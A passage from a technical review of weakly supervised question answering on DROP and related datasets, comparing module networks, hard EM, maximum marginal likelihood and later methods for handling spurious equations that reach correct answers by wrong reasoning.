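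Using a separate encoder is similar to hiding the other words in the NLVR2 experiments, because both prevent one sub-task from using what the network computed for another. But D'Amario and colleagues did not check the modules' outputs, so their gains are evidence about separation but not direct evidence about faithfulness. In a pilot experiment, their networks could lose their advantage when the training programs, as well as the images, lacked variety.

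### Why the tests disagree

Some of the reasons for these differences are well supported. The gold-program results on DROP and CLOSURE show that part of the failure on new questions comes from the parser, where faithful modules cannot help. The SQOOP results show that separating the modules can matter a great deal or very little, depending on how many combinations the training data contain.

Other explanations concern NLVR2, and nobody has tested them in the experiments described here:

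- The flexible `count` reads box vectors that LXMERT computed from the whole sentence, so the basic network may answer long sentences much as LXMERT would. LXMERT's own accuracy on the three splits would help to decide this, but Subramanian and colleagues compared only module networks.
- Even the most faithful network was often wrong about the boxes, and errors build up in a network that depends on its steps. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, seven steps would all be right in 48% of cases and twelve in 28%. A `count` that ignores its input avoids this loss.
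- The gold programs for NLVR2 sometimes use `with-relation` where the sentence states no relation. On the third split, a module that does what its name says may then give a worse result than one that has learned to cope with bad programs.
- None of the splits requires a module to return something that training rewarded it for leaving out, as the switch from longest to shortest does.

The last point would also explain why faithfulness mattered so much for DROP. Faithfulness probably helps on new questions only if they use a part of a module's output that the training questions never needed. One could check this on NLVR2 by training on sentences that mention dogs only with a colour and testing on sentences that count all the dogs.

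### The price in coverage

All the gains on DROP are on questions that the modules can express. On the quarter of DROP that Gupta and colleagues selected in 2019, their network scored 77.4 F1 against 76.5 for MTMSN. This narrow lead is an average over large differences between kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Module network | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger or smaller | 92.7 | 85.1 |
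| Extract a number, such as the length of the shortest kick | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| Which of two events came first or last | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Years between two events | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Extract a name, such as who threw a pass | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Count | 55.7 | 61.6 |

The module network outperformed MTMSN by an especially large margin when both trained on only 10% to 25% of the data, although it had help from the proximity loss and some rule-based labels.

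The order reversed on the full validation set, where the network with the added arithmetic module scored 65.4 and MTMSN scored 72.8. If both models had kept their scores on the selected quarter, the gap on the remaining questions would be about ten points. But the network probably scored lower than before on the selected questions too, since Gupta and colleagues report that training on questions the modules cannot handle damages the modules.

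More faithful modules did not close this gap. Subramanian and colleagues' best text network, trained with labels for its module outputs, scored 65.7 on the full development set, still about seven points below MTMSN. The 2021 study is limited in the same way, because both of its tests of new combinations used only the part of DROP that its modules could express.

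## How does hard EM choose among equations that give the same number?

The model that Dua and colleagues built for DROP answers arithmetic questions without any modules. It picks two numbers from the paragraph or the question and adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic is exact, so no step can do another step's work, as `find` can. But the model can still pick the wrong two numbers and get the right answer. This error can't be detected from the labels, because they contain only answers.

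*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a report of a Tennessee Titans game. The question is how much longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas's longest was 40 yards and Carney's was 36, so the answer is 4. But the report also mentions a 41-yard touchdown pass and two 37-yard field goals, so 41 − 37 gives 4 in two ways. 10 − 6 also gives 4, using a 10-yard pass and the 6 in the Titans' 8–6 record.

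Min and colleagues call each derivation of an answer a solution, and they call a solution spurious if it reaches the right answer by irrelevant reasoning. In their training method, hard EM, the model picks the solution to which it currently assigns the highest probability and trains on it as if a person had marked it correct.

### Listing the equations that fit the answer

The method needs a list of candidates before training starts. For DROP, Min and colleagues take all equations with two numbers and one operation, and call this set Z_tot. The numbers can come from the paragraph, the question or a list of ten constants (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 12, 100 and 1000). Each number gets a plus sign, a minus sign or a percent sign, which multiplies it by 0.01. They then work out every equation and keep those that produce the labelled answer y. The result is the solution set

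Z = { z in Z_tot : f(z) = y }

where f(z) is the value of equation z.

The printed passages of the Titans report contain ten numbers, which form 45 pairs. Each pair gives one sum and two differences, so there are 135 equations without constants. Exactly four of them equal 4: 40 − 36, 10 − 6 and the two versions of 41 − 37. As defined, Z would also include equations made only of constants, such as 7 − 3 and 5 − 1, which have nothing to do with the game.

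Across the 46,973 training questions with numerical answers, Z contains a median of 3 solutions but an average of 8.2, because some questions have many more solutions than the rest.

Equations with two numbers cover 93% of the development questions. Min and colleagues assume that the solution set Z contains the one right solution, but an equation can reach the answer by accident when the right reasoning isn't an equation. Suppose a question asks how many field goals the printed passages mention. The answer is 5, and 41 − 36 gives 5, but the right solution is a count, which one of their two models can't express. Every solution in that model's Z is then spurious, but training still reinforces one of them. Some later methods let the model reject the whole set.

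### Two training objectives

With equations, the summed objective that trains module networks becomes simpler, because every solution in Z gives the right answer with probability 1 and everything else gives it with probability 0. The probability of the right answer y to a question and paragraph x is then just the total probability of Z, and maximum marginal likelihood (MML) training minimises

J_MML = −log Σ P(z | x), summed over z in Z

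Dua and colleagues trained their DROP model this way. The gradient shows how MML divides the credit. The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S, and the derivative of a probability P is P times the derivative of log P. Together these give

∇J_MML = −Σ w(z) · ∇log P(z | x), where w(z) = P(z | x) / Σ P(z′ | x)

Both sums run over Z, so each solution's share of the update equals its share of Z's total probability. This share, w(z), is the model's estimate of the probability that z is the right solution, given that the answer is y.

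Hard EM replaces the sum with a maximum:

J_hard = −log max P(z | x), over z in Z

Hard EM chooses the most likely solution in Z, z̃, and its gradient is −∇log P(z̃ | x). This is the same as ordinary supervised training with z̃ as the label, so the other solutions in Z are treated as wrong.

EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a general procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and updating the model on that estimate. Min and colleagues use the hard version on DROP because they believe only one solution in Z is right. They don't need it to save computation, since summing over a few solutions takes little. *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization* (2016) lists several other names for hard EM, including Viterbi training, and notes that people often see it as an ad hoc shortcut for a calculation that would take too much computation to do in full.

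"A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering" makes two objections to maximum marginal likelihood (MML). First, MML can reach a low loss by giving high probability to any subset of Z, the set of solutions that produce the right answer, even if those solutions are spurious. Second, MML optimises the sum of the probabilities in Z, but the model answers new questions with its single likeliest equation. Suppose three solutions in Z have a probability of 0.2 each and an equation with the wrong answer has 0.25. The model puts 0.6 on the right answer, which gives a fairly low MML loss of 0.51, yet it answers wrongly.

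### One update on the Bironas question

Some invented probabilities show how the two objectives differ. For simplicity, assume that the model scores every equation and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. An update then changes each equation's score in proportion to the equation's weight minus its current probability.

| Equation | Probability | MML weight | Hard EM weight | Change in score, MML | Change in score, hard EM |
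|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 36 (right) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| 41 − 37, one version | 0.12 | 0.375 | 1 | +0.255 | +0.88 |
| 41 − 37, other version | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| 10 − 6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| All equations that don't give 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | −0.68 in total | −0.68 in total |

MML raises the scores of all four solutions and gives 69% of the weight to wrong ones. Hard EM does worse on this question because it puts all its weight on a wrong equation, a touchdown pass minus a field goal, and lowers the score of the right one.

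Hard EM has an advantage when a number appears more than once. MML adds the weights of the two versions of 41 − 37, giving them twice the weight of 40 − 36 together. Hard EM compares each version with 40 − 36 separately. If the likelier version had a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.12, hard EM would pick 40 − 36, while MML would still give the two versions 59% of the weight.

### Why the right equation can catch up

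Min and colleagues don't explain in detail why the solution the model rates most likely should usually become the correct one. Most plausibly, it is because all questions train the same parameters. For questions about how much longer one kick was than another, the correct equation always subtracts the lengths of the two kicks named in the question. The spurious solutions depend on which other numbers are in the report, so they follow no common pattern, and the updates that favour them tend to conflict. Many questions also have only one solution in Z, and on these hard EM is the same as supervised training.

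In the invented example, suppose an equation's score depends partly on its kind, such as "the two kicks in the question" or "a touchdown minus a kick", and that this part of the score is shared across questions. The model trains on the Bironas question and two similar questions where only the right equation gives the correct answer. In each of those two, the right equation has probability 0.10 and a touchdown-minus-kick equation has 0.12.

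- The right kind loses 0.10 on the Bironas question and gains 0.90 on each of the others, so its score changes by +1.70.
- The wrong kind gains 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80 on the Bironas question and loses 0.12 on each of the others, so its score changes by +0.56.

With a learning rate of 1, the ratio of the probability of 40 − 36 to that of the initially favoured version of 41 − 37 rises from 0.83 to 2.6. Hard EM therefore picks the right equation, 40 − 36, the next time the model sees the Bironas question.

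This argument fails if a spurious kind of equation fits many answers, because hard EM then trains on it repeatedly and picks it more and more often. *An Equal-Size Hard EM Algorithm for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (2022) reports this rich-gets-richer effect in a chatbot with several decoders, the parts that write replies. Hard EM assigned each training example to the decoder that was already best at it, and in the end only one decoder was trained. The paper's remedy was to give every decoder an equal number of examples. That doesn't carry over to equations, because the solutions in Z differ from question to question and there is no reason each should be right equally often.

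On the Bironas question, the model ended up predicting the right equation. Min and colleagues recorded how it ranked the solutions in Z during 32,000 training steps. At first it gave every solution a small and roughly equal probability. By step 8,000, it ranked 40 − 36 first and predicted it. At step 16,000 it predicted 37 − 36, which is not in Z because it equals 1, not 4. It had probably mistaken one of Bironas's 37-yard kicks for his longest. It still ranked 40 − 36 first within Z, and by step 32,000 it predicted that equation again.

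The paper's other example compares hard EM with MML. The question asks how many sports at a regional games were not Olympic sports but featured in the Asian Games, and the answer is 10, from 34 − 24. Spurious solutions include "eight + two" and the 10 in a date, so Z evidently includes single numbers too. With hard EM, "eight + two" ranked first at step 1,000, but 34 − 24 ranked first by step 2,000 and was the prediction at steps 16,000 and 32,000. With MML, 34 − 24 did not rank first until step 16,000, and at step 32,000 the model predicted 24 + 5, which is 29.

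Min and colleagues say the MML model fails to give the right solution a high probability. But the model did rank that solution first in Z from step 16,000 on, so it failed to rank the solution above equations outside Z. Each example is a single question that the researchers chose to print.

### How the model scores an equation

The actual BERT model doesn't score whole equations. It gives each word and number in the question and paragraph a probability for each of four tags: unused, plus, minus or percent. The constants get tags too. The probability of an equation is the product of the tags it needs, including "unused" for everything it leaves out:

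P(z | x) = Π pᵢ(tag of item i in z)

This makes it expensive for the model to hedge. Suppose it is undecided between 40 − 36 and 41 − 37, and for simplicity the report has only one 37. The model gives 40 and 41 each a 50% chance of a plus sign, and 36 and 37 each a 50% chance of a minus sign. Then each of the two equations has a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and together they have 0.125. The rest goes to equations that mix the two, such as 40 − 37 and 41 − 36, or to combinations with more or fewer numbers. (The probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12 in the earlier table would therefore be impossible for this model, although dividing them all by ten would make them possible and leave the weights unchanged.)

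The objection that MML accepts any subset of Z is therefore weaker for equations than it seems. A model that splits its probability between 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 has an MML loss of 2.08, while one that puts nearly all its probability on either equation has a loss near 0. MML therefore also favours a single equation in the end, but its updates pull towards several solutions at once. On the Bironas question, it raises the probabilities of the plus tags for 40 and 41 and the minus tags for 36 and 37 together, which also makes 41 − 36 more likely, although that equation gives the wrong answer. Hard EM raises the tag probabilities for only one equation, so a single update doesn't create such mixtures.

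### Annealing

Because hard EM trusts the model's choices, it is riskiest at the start, when the choices are nearly random. Min and colleagues therefore mix the two objectives, a schedule they call annealing. Their aim is to keep the model from committing to its early decisions. As the paper states the rule, training step t uses MML with probability

min(t / τ, 1)

and hard EM otherwise, where τ is a number of steps chosen in advance. This does the opposite of what they intend. At step 0 the probability of MML is 0, so training would start with pure hard EM, and from step τ onwards it would use only MML.

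The formula probably gives the probability of hard EM, not of MML as printed. In the slides for their conference talk, Min and colleagues write "Start with MML" at the start of the schedule and "Mostly Hard EM later" near its end. The results also suggest this, because the BERT model trained with hard EM used τ = 10,000 and under the printed rule would have used only MML from step 10,000. It would then be surprising that it finished 13 points ahead of a model trained with MML throughout. Under the corrected rule, the probability of an MML update is 80% at step 2,000, 20% at step 8,000, and zero from step 10,000.

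*A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem in Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (2021) repeats the printed order. It describes following Min and colleagues on reading comprehension and gives the probability of MML as min(t / τ, 0.8). Read literally, this schedule starts with hard EM and ends mostly with MML. Anyone who reimplements the method from either description could get the order backwards.

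Other work supports starting with MML. *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning* (2022) trains a model that produces all the operations of an equation at once, so the hidden choice is which of the model's positions should hold which operation. MML worked well on short equations and could warm up hard EM. Summing over all the arrangements took too much computation, so the researchers made the sum feasible with an assumption they call "strong (but risky)".

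Annealing made little difference on DROP. With BERT, exact match (the share of answers identical to the label) was 52.31 without annealing, 51.98 with τ = 5,000, 52.82 with τ = 10,000 and 51.74 with τ = 20,000. All four scores come from the same 5,850 development questions, and each has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

Annealing seems to have mattered more for questions whose answers are stretches of text. Min and colleagues report that in a second set of trials, the score rose from 55.83 without annealing to 58.05 with τ = 20,000. They label these trials TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but the scores and the chosen τ match their results for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about story summaries. If these trials used NarrativeQA, hard EM's whole gain over MML, which scored 55.8 there, came from annealing. On DROP, hard EM beat MML by more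 than 12 points without annealing.

### Results on DROP

Min and colleagues tested three training methods on DROP questions with numerical answers. The simplest always trains on the first solution in Z. They used one model built on BERT and another built on QANet, the reading-comprehension model that Dua and colleagues had extended for DROP. The table shows exact-match scores on the development set because Min and colleagues could not obtain test results for this subset.

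| Training method | BERT model | QANet model |
|---|---|---|
| First solution in Z | 42.9 | 36.1 |
| MML | 39.7 | 43.8 |
| Hard EM | 52.8 | 45.0 |

Hard EM scored highest with both models, but its lead over MML was much larger with BERT. With BERT, it beat MML by 13.1 points and the first-solution method by 9.9. With QANet, it beat MML by only 1.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the scores. Min and colleagues describe the improvement as large and consistent across both models, but with QANet it was large only over the first-solution method.

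The order of the other two methods also changes, with MML doing worse than taking the first solution with BERT but much better with QANet. The reason is unclear. The QANet model can add, subtract and count, while the BERT model can add, subtract and handle percentages. Their solution sets therefore differ, and Min and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. They also ran the QANet model without annealing and did not try other settings, though the BERT results suggest that annealing would have changed little.

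On four datasets where the solutions are stretches of text, hard EM beat MML by 1.6 to 3.5 points on the test sets. MML scored about the same on these datasets as training on the first place where the answer appears. Min and colleagues think the first appearance is a strong choice because answers tend to come early in a paragraph; equations have no such natural order.

On the DROP development questions, the two methods did about equally well when Z had no solutions or one, and the advantage of hard EM grew with the number of solutions. The same was true for SQL queries. This fits the idea that the gain comes from choosing between solutions, but questions with a larger Z probably differ in other ways too, such as having smaller answers and paragraphs with more numbers.

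### Commitment and noise

Min and colleagues also measured how strongly each model commits to a solution. Their sparsity score is the share of solutions in Z to which the model gives almost no probability:

sparsity = (number of z in Z with P(z | x) < ε) / (number of solutions in Z)

On DROP, hard EM scored 59 and MML 36 with ε = 0.001. With the stricter ε = 0.0001, the gap was wider, at 54 and 17. The model trained with hard EM rules out more of the solutions, as expected from its objective.

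However, high sparsity doesn't show that the model gives any solution in Z a high probability. A model that gives every solution in Z a tiny probability, because it gives higher probability to equations with wrong answers, would score 100. The score also doesn't depend on which solution in Z is most likely, so Min and colleagues checked a small sample of equations by hand.

Their last test made Z noisier. They ran it on NarrativeQA, where people wrote the answers in their own words, so the answer may not appear in the text. Z originally contained the stretches of text that overlap most with the answer. They loosened this rule to include every stretch whose overlap score was at least as high as the fifth highest, which raised the average size of Z from 4.3 to 7.1.

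| Training method | Original Z | Noisier Z | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 56.07 | 51.14 | −4.93 |
| Hard EM | 58.77 | 57.97 | −0.80 |

MML gives every added solution a share of the update, whereas an added solution affects hard EM only if it becomes the likeliest one. The result is encouraging for DROP, where a more complete list of equations is also noisier. For example, equations with three numbers would cover more questions, but on the Bironas question they would add seven more ways to get 4 from the ten numbers in the printed passages alone, such as 36 + 9 − 41 and 37 − 25 − 8, all spurious. Min and colleagues did not try such a set on DROP, and its noise would differ from the noise on NarrativeQA. There, an added stretch of text may partly overlap with the right one, so the model can still learn something useful from it, whereas an accidental equation teaches the model to use the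 wrong numbers.

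## How often is the chosen equation the wrong one, and what lowers the rate?

To see how often hard EM settles on a wrong equation, Min and colleagues checked 50 development examples from DROP by hand. They report that the model had used the correct equation in 92% of the cases it answered correctly. On NarrativeQA, where a solution is a stretch of text, the figure was 98%.

### What fifty checked answers can show

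The wording doesn't make clear whether all 50 examples had right answers. The model answered 52.8% of these questions correctly, so a random 50 would contain about 26 right answers. The 98% figure for NarrativeQA suggests a sample of about 50 right answers, because a single error gives 98% only in a sample of at least 40 or so. If the DROP sample was built the same way, 46 equations were right and 4 were wrong, which is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 97%. It is therefore very unlikely that a third of the right answers came from wrong equations, but the sample is too small to distinguish two training methods with true rates of 88% and 94%.

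A high rate is also partly expected. On a new question, the model chooses among all equations without knowing the answer, and the check counts a wrong equation only if it happens to produce the right number, which most do not. Of the 135 equations that the ten numbers in the Bironas report allow, 134 are wrong, and only three of those give the right answer, 4.

In training, by contrast, hard EM picks from Z, where every equation gives the right answer. It has to pick an equation for the model to train on even when the model would get the question wrong on its own, and even when Z holds no right solution. The share of wrong equations among those the model trained on could be well above 8%, but Min and colleagues did not measure it.

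They had a much larger sample for WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables that a model answers by writing a database query. Each question comes with an annotated query, which they used only for checking. The model answered 7,110 of 8,421 development questions correctly, and 6,296 of its queries matched the annotated query exactly. Some of the other 814, or 11% of the correct answers, differ harmlessly, such as by counting the entries of another column, but others are real errors. Asked for the battleship listed with a battle on May 13, 1915, the model wrote a query that filters by date and leaves out the type of ship. The 11% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of correct answers that came from spurious queries.

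### How a wrong choice confirms itself

Hard EM uses the model's own best guess as the label, so an update on a wrong equation makes the model more likely to choose it again. In the invented figures for the Bironas question, the right equation was 0.83 times as probable as the favoured wrong one, and one update on that question lowers the ratio to 0.31. After enough such updates, the loss is close to zero whichever equation in Z the model has settled on, so the answer 4 no longer corrects a wrong choice. Only updates from other questions can then reverse it.

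A test in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this happens when the solution set Z is very large. The test trained a query-writing model on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the largest solution sets, which held 1,554.6 queries on average, compared with 315.4 in the whole training set. For each development question, the model had to pick the annotated query from at most ten candidates, all taken from Z and so all giving the right answer. With hard EM it picked correctly 61.3% of the time after two passes through the data and 61.7% after ten. The model was capable of more, since it reached 87.4% with the training method the paper proposes.

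Models trained with hard EM on this set produced the annotated query less than 14% of the time when they had to write the whole query. Min and colleagues had found that hard EM did better than MML on WikiSQL subsets with up to 300 solutions per question, but they measured answer accuracy, and a spurious query can still return the right answer.

### Skipping questions the model is unsure about

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Symbolic Reader*, trained a model that encodes the question and passage and then writes a program, which a computer runs to get the answer. They used hard EM with a confidence threshold. As Shao and colleagues implemented it, the loss for one question is

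J = −1{ P(z̃ | x) > γ } · log P(z̃ | x)

where z̃ is the likeliest solution in Z. The expression in braces is 1 if its probability exceeds the threshold γ and 0 otherwise, so the model skips any question on which even its favourite solution is improbable. The threshold starts low enough to let through at least half of the training questions, and it halves after each pass through the data.

Suppose γ starts at 0.25 and the model's most probable solution for the Bironas question is 41 − 37, with a probability of 0.12. Training skips the question in the first pass and in the second, when γ is 0.125, and uses it in the third, when γ is 0.0625. By then, 40 − 36 may be more probable if the model has learned from the other questions to subtract the lengths of the two kicks named in a question.

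But the threshold tests only confidence, so a confident wrong choice passes. Shao and colleagues found that thresholding produced the right query more often than plain hard EM on the full WikiSQL training set, but less often on the 10,000 hardest questions. On DROP, thresholding raised overall F1 only from 71.88 to 72.35, and the score fell on questions whose answer is several stretches of text. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 1.18 F1 over the best earlier system on DROP, but they also changed the architecture and enlarged the training data, so the threshold may account for little of it.

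Shao and colleagues also tried to repair Z itself. Answering "How many touchdowns did Brady throw?" requires counting particular mentions, and nobody had marked which ones. They report partly solving this by adding programs that the model had written during training and that gave the right answer. This can add a correct solution that Z lacked, but it could also add new spurious ones.

### Rebuilding the question from the solution

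Hard EM does not consider how well a solution fits the wording of the question. Shao and colleagues used this information by adding a second model, a question reconstructor, which tries to produce the question from the passage and a solution. One of their examples asks when the Battle of Powder River began. The passage mentions 1876 twice, once as the year the battle began and once as the year of an event during it. Both mentions give the right number, but only the first fits the question.

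The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the solution z and the pair of question q and answer a, given the passage d:

I(q, a; z | d) = H(q, a | d) − H(q, a | d, z)

H measures uncertainty. The first term depends only on the data, so the best solutions are those that leave the least uncertainty about the question and answer. Shao and colleagues could not compute the second term exactly. They approximated it with the reconstructor's probability P_φ(q | d, z), and they restricted z to Z, where the answer is always right. Training repeats two steps:

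1. Draw a solution from Z with probability w(z), the same weight that MML gives it, and train the reconstructor to produce the question from that solution.
2. Find the solution in Z from which the reconstructor gives the question the highest probability, and train the question-answering model on it as if a person had marked it correct.

In the Bironas example, the question-answering model slightly favours 41 − 37. But 41 is the length of a touchdown pass, so a reconstructor would be more likely to produce a question comparing a touchdown with a field goal from that solution. The numbers in 40 − 36 are the lengths of kicks by Bironas and Carney, the two players the question names. The second step would therefore train the model on 40 − 36, although the model ranks that equation lower. To make this possible, Shao and colleagues feed the reconstructor the contextual vector of each number's position,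 because the figure 37 alone would not identify which of two kicks is meant.

The model's errors can still carry over to the reconstructor, because the model's probabilities determine which solutions the reconstructor learns from. The effect is weaker than in hard EM because the first step samples a solution instead of always taking the most probable one. With the invented figures, the reconstructor trains on 40 − 36 in 31% of the draws for this question, whereas hard EM would never train on it while 41 − 37 was more probable.

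On DROP, Shao and colleagues used this cycle for only the first of 20 passes through the data, then switched to plain hard EM. On WikiSQL, they had noticed that the question-answering model picked better solutions than the reconstructor after enough training. So hard EM seems to work well once something else has guided its first choices.

### What the reconstructor changed

Shao and colleagues compared the methods by training the same program-writing model with each one. They used a smaller text encoder than Chen and colleagues did, and tested on DROP's public development set. The variational method in the last row uses the reconstructor differently.

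| Training method | F1, all questions | Number answers | One stretch of text | Several stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 62.3 | 55.58 | 75.51 | 66.01 |
| Hard EM | 71.88 | 68.70 | 79.25 | 69.63 |
| Hard EM with threshold | 72.35 | 69.39 | 79.79 | 66.38 |
| Mutual information | 72.92 | 70.27 | 79.32 | 70.42 |
| Variational | 36.28 | 52.35 | 10.01 | 8.89 |

(The overall MML figure is an average of its scores by answer type, weighted by their shares of the test questions.)

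On number questions, mutual-information training beat MML by 14.7 points, but plain hard EM also beat MML by 13.1. Mutual-information training's lead over thresholded hard EM is statistically significant for F1 but not for exact match. That lead also depends on using BART, a pretrained language model, as the reconstructor. With a small reconstructor that had no pretraining, the overall score was 72.4, the same as for thresholding.

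Shao and colleagues also checked by hand the solutions to 50 random test examples that their model had answered correctly, and 92% of the solutions were right. Min and colleagues had reported the same figure, but this doesn't show that the rate stayed the same, because the newer sample came from all of DROP, including questions with text answers, and the newer model could also sort, count and combine three numbers.

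A second check, more informative about the difference between methods, covers 50 questions that three models all answered correctly but with different solutions. Mutual-information training produced the right solution for 58% of them, thresholded hard EM for 30% and plain hard EM for 10%. The 48-point gap between the first and last is far too large to be due to chance. But the questions were chosen because the models' solutions differed, and it is unclear how common such questions are. If they made up 5% of the right answers, the gap would change the overall rate of right solutions by only 2.4 points, which a sample of 50 could not detect.

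WikiSQL, with its large solution sets, is the clearest example of how little answer accuracy indicates about whether the model chose the right query. The model produced the annotated query for 24.9% of the test questions with the untrained reconstructor and 45.6% with BART, but its answer accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.4%.

A method that chooses from Z, the set of precomputed solutions, cannot find a solution that Z lacks. One DROP question in the paper requires all four of Sebastian Janikowski's field goals, but the model found only two with either thresholding or the reconstructor. Shao and colleagues suspect the precomputed solutions, since those that sort numbers contain at most two. A program that compares only two kicks still gives the right answer if one of them is the longest, so training on it rewards the same fault as in a `find` module that leaves out the shorter field goals.

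### What happens when every solution counts as right

The variational method comes from Cheng and Lapata (2018), who treated the solution as the hidden cause of the question. Shao and colleagues ran it in three stages, and the second provides a useful test by itself. They started from the model trained with thresholded hard EM, which scored 72.35. For one pass through the data, they then trained it on all the solutions it predicted that gave the right answer, with equal weight, by raising

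Σ log P(z | x)

The reconstructor was learning at the same time but did not yet affect the question-answering model. F1 dropped to 67.93, and Shao and colleagues attributed the drop to the spurious solutions.

This objective is stricter than MML, for which one likely solution is enough. It sums the log-probabilities of the solutions, so a solution with a tiny probability adds a large loss even if another is nearly certain. The model has to spread its probability over all the solutions, right and wrong. The drop of 4.4 points is therefore the result of treating them all as correct, and MML might have caused a smaller drop from the same starting point.

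The third stage used the reconstructor's score to reward solutions sampled from the model, including ones with wrong answers. After 1,000 steps F1 was 36.28, despite efforts to stabilise the training. The score on questions answered by a single span of text collapsed to 10.01, while number questions held up at 52.35. The collapse probably reflects unstable reward-based training more than a problem with rebuilding the question, since the mutual-information method uses the same reconstructor only to choose between solutions.

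### When the sum fits better than the maximum

The results on DROP favour the maximum over the sum, but the better choice depends on how many solutions in Z are right. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared three assumptions on questions whose solutions are places in a document where the answer appears. In the table, "pool" means either the sum of the probabilities, as in MML, or their maximum, as in hard EM. The scores are for models that choose one answer from the whole document, with the sum used throughout.

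| Assumption | Training raises | TriviaQA, F1 | NarrativeQA, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every match is right | Σ log P(z) over all matches | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Every paragraph with a match has a right one | Σ log(pool of P(z) in the paragraph) | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| The document has a right match somewhere | log(pool of P(z) in the document) | 75.3 | 59.2 |

TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents found afterwards, so many matches are irrelevant, and some accepted answers are wrong. One question's answer is "Joan Rivers", but its accepted answers include "Diary of a Mad Diva". The weakest assumption works best on TriviaQA because it allows the model to ignore a whole paragraph. In NarrativeQA, people wrote the answers for the text each question is about, so nearly every paragraph with a match contains a correct one. A weaker assumption there only reduces the number of training examples.

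Cheng and colleagues also confirmed that hard EM beats MML in the set-up of Min and colleagues, where the model scores each paragraph separately and the loss treats each match as a unit. When the model chose a single answer across all the paragraphs, MML did better than hard EM. In every setting, the best objective summed separately over the start and end positions of the answer.

They did not test equations, and their best objective would probably work badly on DROP. It sums over starts and ends separately, so a model can combine the start of one match with the end of another. For text, the result may still overlap with the answer. But on the Bironas question, the model could satisfy such an objective with 41 − 36, which mixes two solutions and gives 5. Summing over whole equations makes more sense when a passage states the same fact twice, because two copies of an equation can then both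 be right.

### Operations chosen by reward

*Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (Saha, Joty and Hoi, 2021) combines a module network with an equation model. The network is trained on answers, without program labels. A grammatical parser splits the question into phrases, such as "goal by Carpenter" and "which is the longest". For each phrase, trained attention gives a weight to every number and date in the passage. The network then chooses one of six operations (count, maximum, minimum, sum, difference, or subtraction from 100) and the numbers to apply it to. It computes the answer with exact arithmetic, except for counts, which come from a trained module.

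An average DROP question has about 12,000 possible combinations of operation and numbers. Saha and colleagues begin training with hard EM, plus a very small reward for the least likely combination that gives the right answer, to keep the network exploring. After some passes through the data, they switch to reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Spurious combinations earn the same reward as right ones, and each affects the update in proportion to its probability, much as in MML. Accuracy jumped at the switch, but they did not report a run with the stages in reverse order.

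On DROP questions with numerical answers, the new network scored 50.97%. GenBERT, a language model that writes its answer digit by digit, scored 42.30% when trained only on DROP. The 2019 module network of Gupta and colleagues scored 58.10% with all three of its kinds of extra label, and between 11.70% and 18.54% when at least one kind was missing. Its modules were not built for most of these questions. On 800 questions of the types they were built for, it scored 62.1% without extra labels, against 66.5% for the new network.

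Saha and colleagues also did the largest hand check of DROP solutions described here. The network answered 2,956 test questions correctly. For 2,335 of them, no other combination that it sampled gave the right answer, which left 620 where it might have reached the answer by chance. They examined 334 of these and judged 28, or 8.4%, to be spurious. In four of the 28, the network counted years where it should have subtracted dates.

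The 8.4% covers only the doubtful cases, so it is not directly comparable to the 8% in the two smaller checks. Applied to all 620 doubtful cases, it gives about 52 spurious answers, or 1.8% of all the right ones. That estimate assumes that the other 2,335 right answers are sound. However, even when only one combination gives the right answer, it may do so by accident if the correct reasoning needs an operation the network lacks.

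The error rate also depends on the standard used to judge the equations. For "how many yards was the longest touchdown pass?", the network selected only the number 40 and applied a sum to it, where the right operation is a maximum over all the passes. Saha and colleagues call that sum spurious when they discuss the example, but in their check they treated any operation on a single number as no operation. In eleven of the answers they accepted, the network selected only the largest or smallest number. By the standard of module-wise faithfulness, the step that finds the numbers did the comparison itself in those cases. Counting them as errors raises the rate from 8.4% to 11.7%.

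A further 88 accepted answers are counts. The counting module returns a number between 1 and 10 without listing what it counted, so the check could confirm that counting was the right operation but not that the network counted the right things. At least one accepted difference is also doubtful. The question concerns the difference between the Steelers' wins and losses in the 1995 season, and the network answered 9 − 8 = 1. According to the passage, they started with three wins and four losses and then won eight of their last nine games, which makes 11 wins and 5 losses, a difference of 6. The accepted answer therefore seems to match a faulty label.

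## Do pretrained modules and written-out steps remove the problem?

Recent systems mostly start from large pretrained models instead of training every module on answers. In some, a language model writes a program that calls vision models trained elsewhere. In others, a language model writes out its reasoning as text before answering. A pretrained detector keeps its function unless someone retrains it, which removes one cause of unfaithful steps. Wrong steps can still lead to right answers, though, and tuning the program-writing model or the reasoning model on final answers again reinforces those steps.

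### Where DROP and CLEVR stand

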